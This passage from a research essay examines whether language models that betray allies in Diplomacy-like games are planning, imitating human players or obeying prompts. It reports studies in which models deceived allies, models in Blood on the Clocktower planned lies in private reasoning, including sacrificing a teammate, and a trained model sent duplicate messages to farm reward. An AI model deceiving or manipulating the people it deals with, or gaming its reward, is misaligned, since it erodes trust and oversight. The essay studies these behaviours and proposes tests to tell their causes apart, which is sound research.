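If two sets each contain two orders and share one, they contain three different orders in total, so D is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. D ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no orders in common.

| Comparison | Average D | Different from ordinary variation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt against itself | 0.294 | |
| I Ching against ordinary prompt | 0.329 | No (p = 0.60) |
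| Tarot against ordinary prompt | 0.368 | Yes (p = 0.021) |

Tarot and I Ching readings each made Claude's reasoning about a third longer, but neither clearly changed how often it held its units. The tarot reading did affect which moves it chose. Chan points out that his tarot prompts recommended a definite posture, such as retreat, while the I Ching passages were more abstract. However, Claude didn't reliably follow the recommended posture.

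This calls for caution about stated reasons in general, but it doesn't make Kimi-K2's diary worthless. A hexagram has no bearing on whether an attack will succeed, so a sensible player should ignore it even when told to discuss it. Kimi-K2 wrote about an army, a province and a supporting fleet, which do affect whether an attack succeeds. Chan's four themes are also a fairly crude way to sort the hexagrams, and they may have missed how Claude read them.

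A diary can also influence later moves. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence about threatening Italy from Kimi-K2's notes, or replacing it with a reminder of the agreement, and replaying the round many times. If Kimi-K2 still attacked Rome just as often, the note did not drive the attack.

### Betrayal on an invented map

If models betray their allies mainly because they have read about Diplomacy, they should do it less in games they haven't read about. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game that is close to this. Four players compete for 12 territories with invented names such as NW Furnace. Each player secretly aims to control two particular regions, and can see only its own territories and those next to them. Players negotiate in private and can send troops to help one another, but no agreement is binding. The researchers chose a small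 map with invented names partly so that models would rely less on what they already know about real places.

The study covered more than 1,100 games using six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In games between models, the players kept about 70% of their agreements. Based on the players' private reasoning, a language model judged that they had sent a deceptive message in about 20% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent one in 31%, yet it kept 78% of its agreements, more than the average model or the human players. A player can evidently deceive others often while keeping most of its promises, for instance by hiding its real goal.

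In one game, Yellow concealed from Blue that their goals conflicted, then formed alliances with both Blue and Green. It persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance and used Blue's support. It attacked Blue on turn 17 and won. The researchers had Yellow's private reasoning as well as its messages, so this is better evidence of a deception lasting several turns than Kimi-K2's diary entry is. It is still one example, which they picked to illustrate how relationships change.

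In one set of games, O'Neill and colleagues also tested obedience by telling the player under test to use deception when necessary. The table compares this player with players that had only the basic prompt, across the same 162 starting positions.

| Measure | Basic prompt | Prompt to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | 21.1% | 83.0% |
| Agreements kept | 70.6% | 62.2% |
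| Games won | 22.2% | 32.7% |

One instruction roughly quadrupled the rate of deception, so the prompt matters a great deal. But the rate may exaggerate the change in behaviour, because the judge relied on the model's private reasoning. A model told to deceive is likely to write about deception there, even when its message to the other player is much the same. The share of agreements the model kept fell by only about eight percentage points. It did win more often, which suggests that at least some of the extra deception was real and useful.

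With the basic prompt, which contained no instruction to deceive, the models still deceived one another in about a fifth of negotiations. This counts against the idea that models deceive only when instructed to, but the prompt wasn't neutral. It included statements that only one player could win and that deals were non-binding, and it used the name "Collude" for the tool that started a conversation.

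It also told them that they were playing a variant of the board game Risk. Models have surely read about Risk, where players often make and break informal alliances. Inventing the map removed some of the familiar material, but the reference to Risk was still a strong hint about how people usually behave in such games.

### Diplomacy in ancient China

Chan's variant is closer to Diplomacy. Seven states compete on a map based on China's Warring States period, with 46 territories and 27 supply centres. Players exchange messages, write their orders in secret and can support one another's units. A state wins by holding 14 centres, or the most centres after 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 played every state in all 61 games.

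Claude, playing Han, proposed peace or an alliance in most of its messages and kept 96% to 100% of its promises of peace, depending on the version of the experiment. Kimi-K2 broke 30% of its promises of neutrality in 2025. Imitation could explain the difference if Claude hadn't learned any stories about betrayal on this map, but there are many other explanations. The models, years and prompts all differed. Han was also so weak that it never won a game, and it can't often have had a chance to profit from attacking a neighbour.

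Another state, Chu, provides better evidence about planning. Its capital is one move from a narrow corridor into the home territory of Qin, a powerful neighbour. After each game, Claude wrote down lessons for each state, and the software gave some of them back to Claude in later games. Chu invaded Qin through the corridor more often as these lessons accumulated (correlation 0.68 in one series of games and 0.87 in another). Nobody had published strategy for Chan's map, so Claude could not have read that this corridor was a good route.

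An invasion is not necessarily a betrayal, and Chan doesn't say how often Chu had promised Qin peace. The result suggests that a 2026 model can improve its attacks through experience on a new map. But the model still had lore it could imitate, because the prompts gave each state a character based on historical and philosophical texts, and the Warring States period has its own well-known stories of shifting alliances.

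In six of the experiment's games, the software mistakenly gave Claude only a hexagram's number and line pattern, without its name or commentary. Claude supplied the name and meaning from memory. This shows that a model can recognise something familiar from very little information, so it may still recognise the Diplomacy map after a researcher renames the provinces.

### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

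The most impressive examples of planning come from a game that requires lying. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf or Mafia. Members of a small evil team know who their teammates are, but members of the larger good team don't. Each night, the evil team's leader, the Demon, kills a player. Each day, the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon. Many players also have special powers.

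Patel ranked the models using 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it should win about 92% of games between them.

In one game, Astra played the evil team. Its Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. Another evil player privately offered to be accused by the Demon, writing "I'm expendable", because its death could make the Demon look honest. The Demon accused it, and the good team executed it. A good player whose power reveals the roles of executed players then confirmed that it had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

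In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the new Demon if the old one died. When the good team was about to execute the Demon, the model joined the attack instead of defending it, but said that if the execution didn't end the game, the others should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. This was a trap, because the evil team wins immediately if the players execute the Saint. Before speaking, the model had written in its private reasoning that the good team would have no way of knowing about the new Demon.

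In both cases, the private plan came before the public lie and depended on predicting how several other players would react. This shows much more planning than Kimi-K2's note about a single attack. Sacrificing a teammate to win trust is a well-known trick in games of this kind, so the models may have learned the basic idea from human players. Using it still required recognizing that it suited the roles in this game and working out the details.

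The rules assigned these models to the evil team, and they could hardly win without lying. The games therefore show that models can plan a deception when they need one, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would choose to betray an ally who trusted it. Patel also picked these games because he found them striking. Astra and Opus 5.5 are more than a year newer than the models in the 2025 Diplomacy games, so their skill is not evidence that o3 or Kimi-K2 planned as well.

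### What training on Diplomacy changed

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy by giving it one point for each supply centre it gained, deducting one for each it lost, and adding 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases. If training a model to gain supply centres makes it plan more and imitate less, one might expect the theatrical language to become less common.

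As training went on, the model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or some other emperor, complete with royal titles. The change was especially sharp about halfway through the 25 training steps. The reward did not include anything for this style. The style may have helped the model win supply centres, perhaps by intimidating its neighbours, or it may have spread by accident along with more useful habits.

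The same training led the model to send duplicate messages, each of which earned points. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, although these earned nothing. This is another reason for caution about diaries, since training can change what a model writes in them without changing its plans.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether training changed how often the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. To test ideas like this, they gave three model judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. They then checked whether knowing the idea made the judges more accurate. Knowing about the Napoleon persona raised accuracy by 47 percentage points. Knowing about the secret aggression appeared to raise it by 27 points, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.65).

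This doesn't show that training left the model's treachery unchanged, because each excerpt was only about 250 tokens long, often too short to contain both a friendly message and the private plan that contradicts it. A better test would check each pact against the next few sets of orders. The study does show that role-play can increase while a model is learning to capture more territory, so frequent role-play in a model's messages is not evidence that the model isn't planning.

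### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test all three explanations with Critical State Analysis, the method of replaying one saved moment of a game many times. They might start with the position described earlier, in which Austria has promised Germany peace and can take the empty province of Munich. They would then replay Austria's decision with three changes, separately and in combination:

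1. **Disguise the game.** Give new names to the provinces, the powers, the types of unit and the game itself, but keep the rules and the connections between provinces the same.
2. **Remove the gain.** Put a German army back in Munich, so that an attack by Austria's army alone would fail.
3. **Make the prompt neutral.** Explain the rules, including how to win, but leave out the calls to expand aggressively and the criticism of holding.

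The explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the model is planning | If it is imitating Diplomacy players | If it is obeying the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the game | About as many attacks on Munich | Fewer | About as many |
| Remove the gain | Far fewer | About as many | Perhaps slightly fewer |
| Make the prompt neutral | About as many | About as many | Far fewer |

A model might attack less on the disguised map because the new names confuse it, so the researchers should also ask it which provinces each unit can reach. Afterwards, they should ask whether it recognised the game. The neutral prompt must still say that 18 centres win. Otherwise a model that plans would have no reason to take Munich, and it would attack less for the same reason as a model that only follows instructions.

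The combinations could be the most informative. Removing the gain might reduce attacks only when the prompt calls for conquest, because the model rarely attacks with a neutral prompt. That would suggest that the prompt gives the model its goal and the model then calculates how to reach it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is compatible with this mixture but doesn't rule out the others.

One position wouldn't be enough, since Munich might be an unusual case. Running each of the eight combinations eight times from each of 40 positions, the number Chan used, would take 2,560 replays. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of 120 replays at under $10, so the whole experiment might cost a little over $200 with a cheap model and much more with a leading one. With 320 replays per combination, differences of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance.

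This test would show what makes a model attack an ally, but not when the model decided to. To find that out, researchers would have to save the game before Austria makes its promise, have the model write a private plan, and then replay the next two or three rounds. If Austria planned to take Munich before it promised peace, and attacked less often when researchers deleted that plan from its notes, that would be good evidence that the betrayal was planned.
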